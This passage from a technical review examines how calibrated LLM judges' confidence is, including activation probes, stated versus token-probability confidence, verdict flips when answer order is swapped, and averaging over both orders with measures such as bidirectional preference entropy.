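Hsiao tested these instructions only on single texts. The warning would work almost unchanged for pairs. A judge could also argue for answer A and then for answer B, though arguing for A first might favour one position. The prompt also includes a warning that the judge is especially overconfident when it answers "False", which has no obvious equivalent in a choice between two answers.

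### Reading confidence from the judge's activations

With an open-weight judge, a user can also measure confidence without relying on the judge's words or its token probabilities. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$c = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d + b$$

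Here $h_1$ to $h_d$ are the activations, and training sets the weights $w_1$ to $w_d$ and the constant $b$ so that $c$ predicts whether the verdict is right. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes for eight judges. These were three general Llama and Qwen models, three versions of those models trained for judging (the J1 family), Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-OSS 20B.

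Each judge wrote out its reasoning, including any doubts, before giving a verdict. The probe then read the activations at the last token, from a layer that was near the middle in most of the models. It was trained on 4,000 pairs from the PPE dataset, half labelled with human preferences and half with which answer was correct. Training minimised the Brier score and did not change the judge.

Radharapu and colleagues tested the probes on other PPE pairs and on two benchmarks absent from the training data. They compared the probes with stated confidence and with the share of ten runs that gave the majority verdict. The table gives the average ECE for the six Llama and Qwen judges, excluding Scout and GPT-OSS.

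| Test data | Stated | Ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correct answers | 0.134 | 0.165 | 0.042 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.066 |
| JudgeBench | 0.162 | 0.190 | 0.085 |
| RewardBench | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.129 |

The probes were best calibrated on the first three sets and worst on RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate and the probes' confidence estimates were too low. Radharapu and colleagues describe this underconfidence as useful where errors have serious consequences. It may have arisen because the probes learned how often these judges are right on harder pairs and applied that rate to easier ones.

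The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from 4,000 labelled pairs, while the stated confidences were left uncorrected. A fairer test would first use the same labels to correct the stated confidences. The AUROC results on JudgeBench suggest that this correction could close much of the gap, because the probes ranked verdicts only slightly better than stated confidence did.

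| Judge | Token probability | Stated | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.524 |
| Llama 70B | 0.515 | 0.580 | 0.581 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.554 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.596 | 0.620 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.515 | 0.692 | 0.712 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.643 | 0.689 | 0.691 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.435 | 0.645 | 0.620 |

With 620 pairs, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.025, so most of the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. Still, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than token probability for six of the seven judges, the reverse of what Badshah and colleagues found.

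One likely reason is that these judges reasoned before giving a verdict, which leaves little information in the token probability. The benchmarks also differed, and the way token probability was measured may have differed too. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, the token-probability results are almost identical to those for perplexity, which averages over all the tokens in a text. This suggests that the paper averaged over the whole reply instead of using only the verdict token.

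Like stated confidence, a probe needs only one run of the judge, so it takes about a tenth as much compute as ten runs. But it requires labelled pairs and access to the judge's activations, which commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra don't provide. It may also need retraining whenever the judge changes. A probe trained on different labels can predict other outcomes, such as whether a verdict will flip.

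### Why the two numbers differ

A verdict-token probability is how likely the judge is to write a given verdict token next, while a stated probability is the judge's answer to a question about the comparison. The two can differ even when the judge makes no mistake.

Suppose a judge's evidence gives answer A a 60% chance of being better. A judge that always picks A on such pairs will be right 60% of the time, while one that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time will be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training that rewards correct verdicts therefore favours always picking A, with a token probability close to 1. The judge's stated probability that A is better should still be 0.6.

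Whether models can answer that question well is less clear. According to *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a stated confidence could restate the token probabilities or reflect a separate assessment of how well the answer fits the question. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarises evidence for a separate assessment. Models appear to compute a confidence while writing an answer, store it in the activations next to the answer and retrieve it when asked. The stored information explains differences in stated confidence that token probabilities don't.

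Even when stated confidence is a separate assessment, it can be less informative than token probabilities. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a study of the small model Gemma 3 4B, a measure based on token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence did. The paper suggests that the model contains useful information about its own correctness that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. The JudgeBench results give only weak support for this in judges. If the judges contained much more information than their stated confidence reflected, the probes should have ranked their verdicts much better, although a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

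### Tasks where token probabilities did better

Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, found that token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence for four open-weight models. The models scored texts from 0 to 100 on 14 qualities, such as politeness and formality, and a score counted as correct if it was close enough to the human rating. The researchers also tried a hybrid, in which they asked the model whether its own score was correct and read the probability it gave to "True". The table gives the calibration error.

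| Model | Token probability of the score | Stated | Probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.180 | 0.459 | 0.597 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.228 | 0.540 | 0.357 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.207 | 0.425 | 0.693 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.212 | 0.478 | 0.513 |

The hybrid did worse than stated confidence for three of the four models. Asking about correctness therefore doesn't guarantee a good estimate, even when the answer comes from a token probability.

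The advantage in the first column is mostly a matter of scale. After Wang and colleagues fitted a standard correction to 1,000 labelled examples per task, the Brier scores for Qwen2.5-7B were 0.211 with token probabilities and 0.215 with stated confidence. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, stated confidence was better, at 0.157 against 0.170. Token probabilities measure certainty about the exact number, but a near miss also counted as correct, so their lower level may have matched the models' accuracy partly by luck.

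The wording of the prompt can also determine which signal does better. In Kim and Kang's question-answering tests, rewording the prompt clearly changed which signal had the higher AUROC in 8 of 20 settings. When the models instead saw a list of options and answered with a letter, the better signal never changed. A pairwise judge also answers with a letter, so the comparison may be more stable for judges, but Kim and Kang did not test judging or models that reason before answering.

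Their results also give a reason to doubt the confidence a model states in another model's text, which is what a judge usually assesses. On average, the models stated only 0.056 more confidence in a correct answer than in another model's wrong answer to the same question. In 46% of cases they gave both answers the same confidence, and in 22% they gave the wrong answer higher confidence. These models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and saw one answer at a time, so a strong judge that sees both answers together may do better.

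Stated confidence doesn't always beat token probabilities in larger models either. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, two of the eight judges with both signals (DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Nemo) had lower ECE with token probabilities. Two signals with similar averages, like those Xie and colleagues found, may also differ on which verdicts are doubtful.

The choice also depends on how the number will be used. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that users rely on what a model tells them, while systems that accept or reject answers automatically can use token probabilities. For a judge that gives its verdict immediately and exposes its probabilities, the evidence from pairs favours using the token probability to decide which verdicts to accept. For a judge that reasons first, the evidence favours asking it for a probability. This evidence all comes from a few open-weight models, so anyone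 using a different judge should compare the two signals on a sample of labelled pairs, using the prompt they intend to keep.

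## Does a confident verdict survive when the answers change places?

Confident verdicts from most strong recent judges nearly always survive when the answers change places. Li and colleagues recorded 1,605 pairwise verdicts that GPT-6 Astra gave with a confidence of 0.9 or more, and none of them flipped when the answers were swapped. Small open models can be just as confident and still flip. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, and on most pairs where the verdict flipped, the model's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders.

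### Why one order cannot settle it

It helps to write confidence as log-odds. If a judge gives answer X a probability of *p*, the log-odds of X are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 2.9 at 95%. Suppose the log-odds have two parts. One is *d*, the judge's preference for X on content. The other is *b*, its pull towards whichever answer comes first. The pull helps X when X comes first and hurts it when Y does:

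$$\text{X first: } \ln\frac{p(X)}{p(Y)} = d + b \qquad\qquad \text{Y first: } \ln\frac{p(X)}{p(Y)} = d - b$$

The verdict flips when these two numbers have opposite signs, which happens when position outweighs content (|*b*| > |*d*|). The table shows two judges with identical confidences.

| *d* (content) | *b* (position) | Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
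| 0.5 | 3 | X, 97% | Y, 92% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | X, 97% | X, 92% | No |

With X first, both judges give X 97%. We can calculate the sum of *d* and *b* from that order alone, but not how much each contributes.

*DIAL* (2026) separates content from position in this way to rank answers from LLM judges' verdicts, and traces the method to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977. *OSCAR* (2026) shows that if an analyst leaves position out, the judge's estimated sensitivity to quality falls from 1 to 0.08 as the pull of position grows from 0 to 4, although its true sensitivity stays the same. A judge with a strong position bias can therefore seem unable to tell good answers from bad ones.

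If *b* were known and the same for every pair, one order would be enough to tell whether a verdict survives the swap. If the judge leans towards the first answer, a verdict for the second answer always survives, because the swap moves that answer into the favoured position. A verdict for the first answer survives only if that answer's log-odds are above 2*b*, because the swap lowers them by that amount. This requires a confidence above 73% when *b* = 0.5 and above 99.75% when *b* = 3.

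By the same algebra, a verdict given with 90% confidence in one order can flip in the other only if the pull exceeds 1.1. If the verdict flips and the judge is over 95% confident in both orders, the pull must exceed 2.9.

This simple model assumes that *b* is equally strong in both orders and ignores flips caused by chance. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), Qwen3.8-27B changed about 15% of its verdicts when the answers changed places, but also about 9% when it received the same prompt again.

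### Small models that are sure both ways

Yu and colleagues used passages from the TREC Deep Learning tracks of 2019 and 2020, a web search benchmark. Human assessors had graded each passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3. The researchers sorted each query's passages into best, acceptable and unacceptable, and paired passages from different groups. Four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters judged every pair in both orders and had to pick a winner. Their confidence was the token probability of the label they chose.

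| Model and year of data | Flips | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, 2019 | 43.7% | 50.4% | 5.9% | 0.979 | 0.963 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 2019 | 32.0% | 57.6% | 10.4% | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| Mistral-7B, 2019 | 35.6% | 56.5% | 7.9% | 0.978 | 0.961 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2019 | 45.4% | 50.6% | 4.0% | 0.974 | 0.946 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 2020 | 39.9% | 53.8% | 6.3% | 0.989 | 0.970 |
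| Llama-3.2-3B, 2020 | 23.8% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 0.982 | 0.981 |
| Mistral-7B, 2020 | 30.4% | 61.4% | 8.2% | 0.984 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2020 | 41.5% | 54.4% | 4.0% | 0.982 | 0.962 |

The flip rates range from 24% to 45%, but the lowest, for Llama on the 2020 data, is probably a misprint. The three shares in each row should add up to 100%, and in that row they add up to only 94%. A flip rate of 29.8% would make up the difference.

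On about 75% of the flipped pairs, confidence exceeded 0.95 in both orders. The paper doesn't report how many stable pairs reached that level, but the figures set a rough lower limit on how often such confident verdicts flip. If the 75% holds for each model and every stable pair was also above 0.95 in both orders, flips would make up 24% to 38% of the pairs with that much confidence, depending on the model. If fewer stable pairs were that confident, the share would be higher.

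A judge can flip even when it clearly prefers one answer on content. Flips therefore don't establish that a model treats two passages as equally relevant, though Yu and colleagues, who call the flips "ties", interpret them that way. With *d* = 2 and *b* = 5, a judge would give X 88% if position had no effect, but it is 99.9% sure of X in one order and 95.3% sure of Y in the other. The models flipped on nearly a third of the pairs with one best and one unacceptable passage, where the difference in quality should have been easiest to see.

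Confidence also did little to separate right from wrong among the stable verdicts. On the 2019 data, excluding flipped pairs, Gemma's average confidence was 0.979 when it was right and 0.963 when it was wrong, and no model had a gap above 0.028. Stability was more informative, since 85% to 93% of the verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were right.

### Predicting a flip from one run

*Will the Judge Flip?* directly tests whether signals from one answer order predict that the verdict will flip when the answers are swapped. Three small Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B judged 534 JudgeBench pairs, writing brief reasoning, then a confidence from 0 to 100, then the verdict. In a check on 100 pairs, repeating the prompt changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 verdicts, depending on the judge, so these flips came from the order and not from chance.

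The researchers compared two main signals. The first, the logit margin, is the gap between the logits of the two verdict letters, so it carries the same information as a renormalised verdict-token probability. The second came from a linear probe on the activations just before the verdict, similar to the probes Radharapu and colleagues trained to predict correctness. The table gives the AUROC for predicting flips.

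| Judge | Flip rate | Logit margin | Probe | Logit margin, same verdict | Probe, same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.577 | 0.640 | 0.532 | 0.635 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.657 | 0.762 | 0.618 | 0.744 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.743 | 0.850 | 0.592 | 0.785 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 0.518 | 0.621 | 0.509 | 0.614 |

The last two columns compare flipping and stable pairs only when the judge gave them the same verdict in the first run. If a judge leans towards one position, its verdicts for that position are more likely to flip, so the verdict alone helps predict a flip, regardless of confidence. With this clue removed, the margin's AUROC fell to between 0.509 and 0.618, not far above chance, while the probe's fell much less.

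Stated confidence did little to improve the prediction. When the researchers combined it with the margin, the verdict and the difference in length between the answers, the AUROC rose by at most 0.033 over the margin alone, and for Llama it fell slightly. They note that asking for the confidence before the verdict may have made it less informative.

The activations therefore contain information about a coming flip that the judge's confidence doesn't reflect. The probes also worked on 1,802 MT-bench comparisons without retraining, with AUROCs from 0.685 to 0.853. Training a probe requires no human labels, only pairs that the judge has judged in both orders. But the paper doesn't test how many second runs a user could safely skip.

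In the first run, the judges' verdicts matched the reference label on 60% to 69% of the stable pairs, so 31% to 40% of the verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were wrong. On the flipping pairs, 47% to 51% matched. A rate near 50% is expected there, because exactly one of the two verdicts on a flipping pair is right.

### Larger and newer judges

Li and colleagues ran the order swap with 18 judges on their 1,850 preference pairs. JEV flipped on 95 pairs, only 3 of them at a confidence of 0.9 or more. Its flip rate fell as its confidence rose, from 46% below 0.6 to 22%, 10% and 1.5% in the three groups between 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.2% at 0.9 or above.

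The table covers all the judges. Confidence is the judge's confidence in its verdict in the first of the two orders. The percentages combine several of the paper's counts and are approximate because some judges gave invalid replies.

| Judge | Pairs that flip | Flips at 0.9 or above | Flip rate at 0.9 or above | Flip rate below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.2% | 0 of 23 | 0% | 9% |
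| JEV | 5.1% | 3 of 95 | 0.2% | 17% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 5.3% | 4 of 86 | 0.3% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.4% | 7 of 45 | 0.4% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1% | 10 of 76 | 0.7% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.0% | 18 of 111 | 1.5% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9.6% | 17 of 171 | 1.7% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.7% | 28 of 87 | 1.8% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.2% | 40 of 77 | 2.4% | 25% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7.7% | 48 of 140 | 3.8% | 16% |
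| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.4% | 28 of 230 | 4.6% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 80 of 208 | 5.9% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 98 of 152 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.3% | 52 of 245 | 6.0% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 10.1% | 131 of 187 | 7.9% | 29% |
| Laya, English version | 61.8% | 20 of 1,143 | 18% | 65% |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 71.3% | 0 of 1,319 | | 71% |
| PairRM | 13.2% | 38 of 244 | | |

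The second version of Laya gave only one verdict at 0.9 or above. PairRM is an older ranking model that writes no text, and the paper doesn't count its confident verdicts.

All 15 LLM judges flipped less often when they were confident. Li and colleagues still warn that some judges flip while confident. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a confidence of 0.9 or above in 52% of its flips, Gemini 3 Flash in 64% and Qwen3.5 in 70%. Those shares are high partly because these judges are confident about almost everything. Qwen3.5 gave 90% of its verdicts at 0.9 or above, and 7.9% of those flipped, compared with 29% of the rest.

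The judges still differ greatly in how often their confident verdicts flip. Among verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or above in one run, about one in 13 from Qwen3.5 flips when the answers change places, compared with one in 43 from Gemini 3.1 Pro and one in 431 from JEV. GPT-6 Astra had no flips in 1,605 such verdicts, but its true rate could be as high as about 0.2%, so we can't tell from these data whether it flips less often than JEV.

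The flips also show that *b* is not always a fixed property of the judge. A fixed lean fits Qwen3.5 fairly well, since it chose the first answer in both orders on 167 of its 187 flipped pairs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's lean changed direction between datasets. It favoured the first answer on 22 of its 32 flipped pairs from RewardBench, and the second answer on 37 of its 45 from JudgeBench. For a judge like that, a user can't measure *b* on one set of pairs and use it to predict flips on another.

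JEV's confident verdicts were stable in two further tests. In the first, JEV changed its verdict on 381 of 4,500 RM-Bench pairs when the answers swapped places, and its confidence was 0.9 or above in 16 of those cases. The second test gave JEV four answers at a time, in four different arrangements. It changed its choice on 13 of 100 prompts, and its average confidence on each of the 13 was below 0.56.

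A confident verdict may stay the same when the answers are swapped and still be wrong. Of GPT-6 Astra's verdicts with confidence of 0.9 or above, 52 were wrong according to the supplied labels. None of its confident verdicts flipped, so a second run with the answers swapped would have exposed almost none of these errors. For JEV, it would have exposed at most 3 of 33 confident errors.

### Judges that return only probabilities

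Lukassen and colleagues call judges like JEV "typed decision models". They tested eight of them by changing the prompt in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as swapping the order of the answers or adding a claim that 90% of people preferred the worse answer.

When most of these tests were pooled, 30% of verdicts with confidence below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Each additional 0.1 of confidence roughly halved the odds of a flip, and the slope was similar for all eight models. These figures describe the order swap only loosely, because it was just one of the pooled tests, but they resemble JEV's results on Li and colleagues' pairs.

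For the order swap alone, the paper reports how many verdicts per 100 changed, minus the number that changed when the same prompt was repeated.

| Judges | Verdicts changed by the swap, per 100 |
|---|---|
| JEV, Perplexity Decider | 8 |
| D1 | 12 |
| Clef | 14 |
| Solar Decide | 15 |
| Kev 4B, Clef Flash | 19 |
| Tev1 4B | 24 |
| Five LLM judges from 2026 | 1 to 6 |
| GPT-4o | 21 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 |

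The five recent LLM judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were much less sensitive to the order of the answers than the two older ones. Every prompt told the judges to ignore the order, but it still biased the typed decision models.

A judge's confidence can also change while its verdict stays the same. In the order swap and three other tests, on 19% to 24% of prompts, the typical typed decision model kept its verdict but its probability moved by more than 0.10. This matters to anyone who uses the probability as a score, such as a reward in training.

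A verdict that survives a swap can still flip after other irrelevant changes. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, the typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and even confident verdicts flipped. The rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. Adding a fake citation to the better answer also flipped confident verdicts.

Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, found that Laya's confidence also predicted flips on 951 multiple-choice questions. They reordered the options several times and counted a flip if the answer ever changed. Laya flipped on 54% of the questions in the least confident third, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the most confident third.

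### Why do the results differ?

Model size may partly explain why some judges' confident verdicts are more stable than others', but it can't be the whole explanation. The judges in Yu and colleagues' experiment and in *Will the Judge Flip?* had at most 8 billion parameters, while many of the judges with stable confident verdicts are leading commercial models. But two of the typed decision models have only 4 billion parameters, and their confidence predicted flips about as well as that of the larger ones. Qwen3.5 is much larger than Yu and colleagues' models, yet it flipped on 7.9% of its confident verdicts.

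Flip rates also vary with the task. The four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* flipped on 32% to 50% of JudgeBench pairs but 17% to 38% of MT-bench comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 2.1% of RewardBench pairs and 12.9% of JudgeBench pairs. Different judges also tend to flip on the same pairs. In Lukassen and colleagues' order swap, when one typed decision model flipped on a pair, another flipped on it 32% of the time, compared with 14% when the first did not flip. A possible reason, based on the algebra, is that *d* is small for every judge when two answers are close in quality, so even a weak pull toward one position can decide the verdict.

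Hard pairs need not produce confident flips, though, because a judge can lower its confidence on them. Whether it does may depend on how well it can do the task. Laya's confidence was informative on Khan and L's multiple-choice questions, where it was right 69% of the time. On Li and colleagues' answer pairs, its accuracy was at chance and its verdict flipped on most pairs. This comparison suggests a link but doesn't establish one, because the two tests also differed in format and in how flips were counted.

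How the researchers obtained confidence may matter as much. Yu and colleagues read token probabilities, Li and colleagues had the generative judges state their confidence, and typed decision models are built to return probabilities. Some token probabilities are too extreme to show any doubt. When Xu had gpt-oss-120b answer a fact-checking question with a single letter, the letters for the other verdicts had log probabilities between −24 and −30.

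Villuri and colleagues found that reading the verdict from the first token can create flips, especially with Qwen3 judges. When Yu and colleagues forced four models to choose between two passages, Qwen3-8B had the highest flip rate on both datasets. Reading the first token may have inflated that rate, but this is conjecture.

None of these experiments varied the judge's size, the task and the source of the confidence one at a time, so how much each contributes is also conjecture. A cleaner test would run one small open judge on one set of pairs in both orders, then compare how often its verdicts flip at each level of token probability and at each level of stated probability.

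Users can check their own judge without labels by running a sample of pairs in both orders and counting how many verdicts above their confidence threshold flip. If none of 300 confident verdicts flips, the true flip rate on similar pairs is probably below 1%.

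## Does judging in both orders give a better signal?

Judging in both orders usually gives a better signal, because a preference for one position raises an answer's probability in one order and lowers it in the other. It can raise accuracy by at most about half the flip rate, which is the share of pairs where the verdict changes with the order. On those pairs, a single order is right about half the time, while a perfect way of combining the two runs would always be right. The maximum gain is therefore 0.6 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra, which flipped on 1.2% of the pairs that Li and colleagues tested, and almost 23 points for Qwen3-8B, which flipped on 45.4% of the 2,019 pairs that Yu and colleagues tested.

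### Averaging the two orders

The previous section described two judges, one whose verdict flipped and one whose verdict held. The table averages each judge's probabilities for answer X over the two orders.

| Judge | X first | Y first | Mean probability for X | Mean taken in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Held | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The two judges looked identical in the first order, but their means across both orders are clearly different. The mean would also separate most of the flips that Yu and colleagues found from consistent verdicts, because confidence in those flips was usually above 0.95 in both orders. If a judge gives X more than 0.95 in one order and less than 0.05 in the other, the mean lies between 0.475 and 0.525, which is close to even odds.

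The last column averages the log-odds and then converts the result back to a probability. For the judge that flipped, the log-odds of X are 3.5 and −2.5, which average 0.5, or a probability of 0.62. For the other judge they are 3.5 and 2.5, which average 3, or a probability of 0.95. If position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds in one order and subtracts the same amount in the other, averaging removes the effect of position.

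Averaging the probabilities from the two orders doesn't fully cancel the position effect, because the same effect changes a probability less near 0 or 1. Without any position effect, the judge that flipped would give X 0.62. Position raises this by only 0.35 when X comes first but lowers it by 0.55 when Y comes first, so the mean is too close to one half.

With two options, averaging the log-odds from both orders always favours the same answer as averaging the probabilities. The two methods also rank pairs identically if the position effect is the same on every pair. But one extreme run can dominate the log-odds mean. If the log-odds of X are 24 in one order and −3 in the other, the log-odds mean gives X a probability above 0.9999, while the probability mean gives it 0.52. Some judges produce token probabilities that extreme, so the probability mean is the safer default for deciding which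 verdicts to accept.

### Bidirectional preference entropy

Badshah and colleagues convert the mean probability into an uncertainty score called bidirectional preference entropy, or BPE. If $\bar{p}$ is the mean probability for X, then

$$\mathrm{BPE} = -\bigl[\,\bar{p}\log\bar{p} + (1-\bar{p})\log(1-\bar{p})\,\bigr]$$

With logarithms to base 2, the score runs from 0 bits, when the judge is certain in both orders, to 1 bit, when the mean is one half. It is about 1.00 bits for the judge that flipped its verdict and 0.30 bits for the one that kept it. The entropy would be 0.19 bits for both if computed from the first order alone. The paper uses natural logarithms, so its maximum is 0.69.

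BPE ranks verdicts from most to least doubtful in the same order as the averaged confidence (the larger of $\bar{p}$ and $1-\bar{p}$), because it falls steadily as the mean moves away from one half. Badshah and colleagues also convert BPE back into that confidence to compute ECE and AUROC, so any improvement in either metric comes from the averaging, not the entropy formula.

This comparison used the same four open-weight judges and 2,000 pairs per benchmark as the one between token probability and stated confidence. In the table, "One order" means the verdict-token probability from a single run.

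| Judge and benchmark | ECE, one order | ECE, stated | ECE, BPE | AUROC, one order | AUROC, stated | AUROC, BPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MT-bench | 0.239 | 0.146 | 0.143 | 0.658 | 0.497 | 0.685 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RewardBench | 0.210 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.727 | 0.496 | 0.744 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Chatbot Arena | 0.218 | 0.129 | 0.138 | 0.709 | 0.477 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MT-bench | 0.234 | 0.114 | 0.174 | 0.704 | 0.450 | 0.777 |
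| Qwen2.5-14B, RewardBench | 0.140 | 0.090 | 0.103 | 0.739 | 0.502 | 0.809 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Chatbot Arena | 0.207 | 0.114 | 0.169 | 0.697 | 0.476 | 0.744 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MT-bench | 0.198 | 0.189 | 0.172 | 0.706 | 0.457 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, RewardBench | 0.107 | 0.213 | 0.071 | 0.799 | 0.477 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Chatbot Arena | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.151 | 0.732 | 0.483 | 0.742 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MT-bench | 0.185 | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.741 | 0.484 | 0.744 |
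| Llama-3.1-70B, RewardBench | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.752 | 0.485 | 0.761 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Chatbot Arena | 0.138 | 0.073 | 0.112 | 0.735 | 0.472 | 0.736 |

BPE was better calibrated than the single-order probability in all 12 rows, with an ECE 0.052 lower on average. Part of this improvement came from higher accuracy, which rose by 1.5 percentage points on average when the orders were combined, and by 5.0 for Qwen2.5-7B on RewardBench. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than BPE in seven of the 12 rows, but its AUROC was close to chance.

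The gain in discrimination varied more between judges. BPE raised AUROC by 0.047 to 0.073 for Qwen2.5-14B, but by only 0.001 to 0.009 for Llama-3.1-70B, which is too little to matter with 2,000 pairs. For Llama, a second run mainly corrected some overconfidence.

Badshah and colleagues also tried reducing each run to a vote, so that confidence depended only on whether the two verdicts agreed. This gave the same verdicts as BPE but a lower AUROC in every row. Its AUROC was also lower than that of the single-order probability in 11 of the 12 rows and tied in the other. Voting assigns the same confidence to every stable verdict, whether the judge gave its preferred answer a probability of 0.55 or 0.99.

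BPE had a higher AUROC than Simulated Annotators in all six comparisons and a lower ECE in five. Simulated Annotators, which has a judge imitate several people, needed five runs per pair here, so more calls alone don't explain BPE's advantage.

BPE needs token probabilities, which some judges, such as GPT-6 Astra, don't return. A user could average such a judge's stated probabilities in the same way, but these results come from older judges and don't show how well that would work.

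### Estimating the position effect from many comparisons

Half the sum of the two log-odds for a pair measures the judge's preference for X based on content, and half their difference measures its bias toward the first position. That bias is 3 for the judge whose verdict changed with the order and 0.5 for the judge whose verdict stayed the same.

If a judge returns only verdicts, a single pair isn't enough, and an analyst has to pool many comparisons. Three recent methods do this with variants of one model. For judge *k* comparing items *i* and *j*,

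$$\ln\frac{\Pr(i \text{ preferred})}{\Pr(j \text{ preferred})} = \gamma_k\,(s_i - s_j) \pm b_k$$

Here $s_i$ is the quality score of item *i*, $\gamma_k$ is judge *k*'s sensitivity to differences in quality, and $b_k$ is that judge's position effect. The sign is plus when *i* comes first and minus when *j* does.

*DIAL* gives each judge its own set of scores for the chatbots it compares, so it needs no separate sensitivity. It can estimate the position effect even if the judge never sees the same pair in both orders. Suppose chatbot P's answer comes before Q's, Q's before R's, and R's before P's. Adding up the three log-odds for the answer shown first cancels every quality score and leaves three times the position effect:

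$$(s_P - s_Q + b) + (s_Q - s_R + b) + (s_R - s_P + b) = 3b$$

*DIAL* tested this on human votes from Chatbot Arena, MT-bench and PandaLM, with five judges that were sensitive to order. When only 5% of the comparisons had the answers swapped, a method that ignored position predicted the held-out votes much worse. *DIAL*'s predictions stayed stable, even with eight added artificial judges that responded only to position. *DIAL* also uses a limited number of human votes to adjust the scores, because a judge without position bias can still disagree with people.

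*OSCAR* uses the full equation and adds terms for answer length and for answers from the judge's own model family. Adding a position term cut log loss on held-out verdicts by 14% to 23% in a reanalysis of 65,208 judgments from four datasets. Log loss is higher when a model gives a low probability to the actual verdict. On MT-bench, the position term also moved GPT-4 ahead of Claude-v1, matching the ranking from human votes.

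Those verdicts came from LLM judges, however, and accounting for position explains a judge's behaviour much better than it predicts what people prefer. When the researchers used the resulting scores to predict human votes on MT-bench, the position term lowered log loss by only about 1.5%, from 0.5687 to 0.5604.

*OSCAR* also shows that averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders can make it seem less sensitive to quality than it is. Let *D* be the probability that a judge picks the first of two equally good answers, minus the probability that it picks the second. When two answers are close in quality, averaging multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity by about $1 - D^2$. A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time has a *D* of 0.8, so it appears about 36% as sensitive as it is.

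The judge that flipped in the earlier example shows the same effect. Its preference for X on content was 0.5 in log-odds, but its mean probability of 0.523 corresponds to log-odds of only 0.09.

Averaging greatly reduces sensitivity only for strongly biased judges. On a dataset with 18 judges, Llama-4-Scout kept 54% of its position-adjusted sensitivity after averaging and gemma-3n-E4B kept 71%, but the median across the 15 judges with usable estimates was 93%. The distortion matters to anyone who drops judges that seem insensitive, because it can change their ranking. On another dataset, Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges in sensitivity without a position term and 15th with one.

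The correction doesn't work for every judge, though. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs. In a held-out test, its estimated sensitivity was zero even with the correction for position.

*DIAL* identifies a related problem with ranking chatbots by probabilities averaged over both orders. Suppose that, in log-odds, the position effect is 3, P is better than Q by 1, and Q is better than R by 1, so P should be better than R by 2. Averaging shrinks the two gaps of 1 to 0.20 each and the gap of 2 to 0.54. Because 0.20 and 0.20 don't add up to 0.54, no single set of scores fits all three comparisons.

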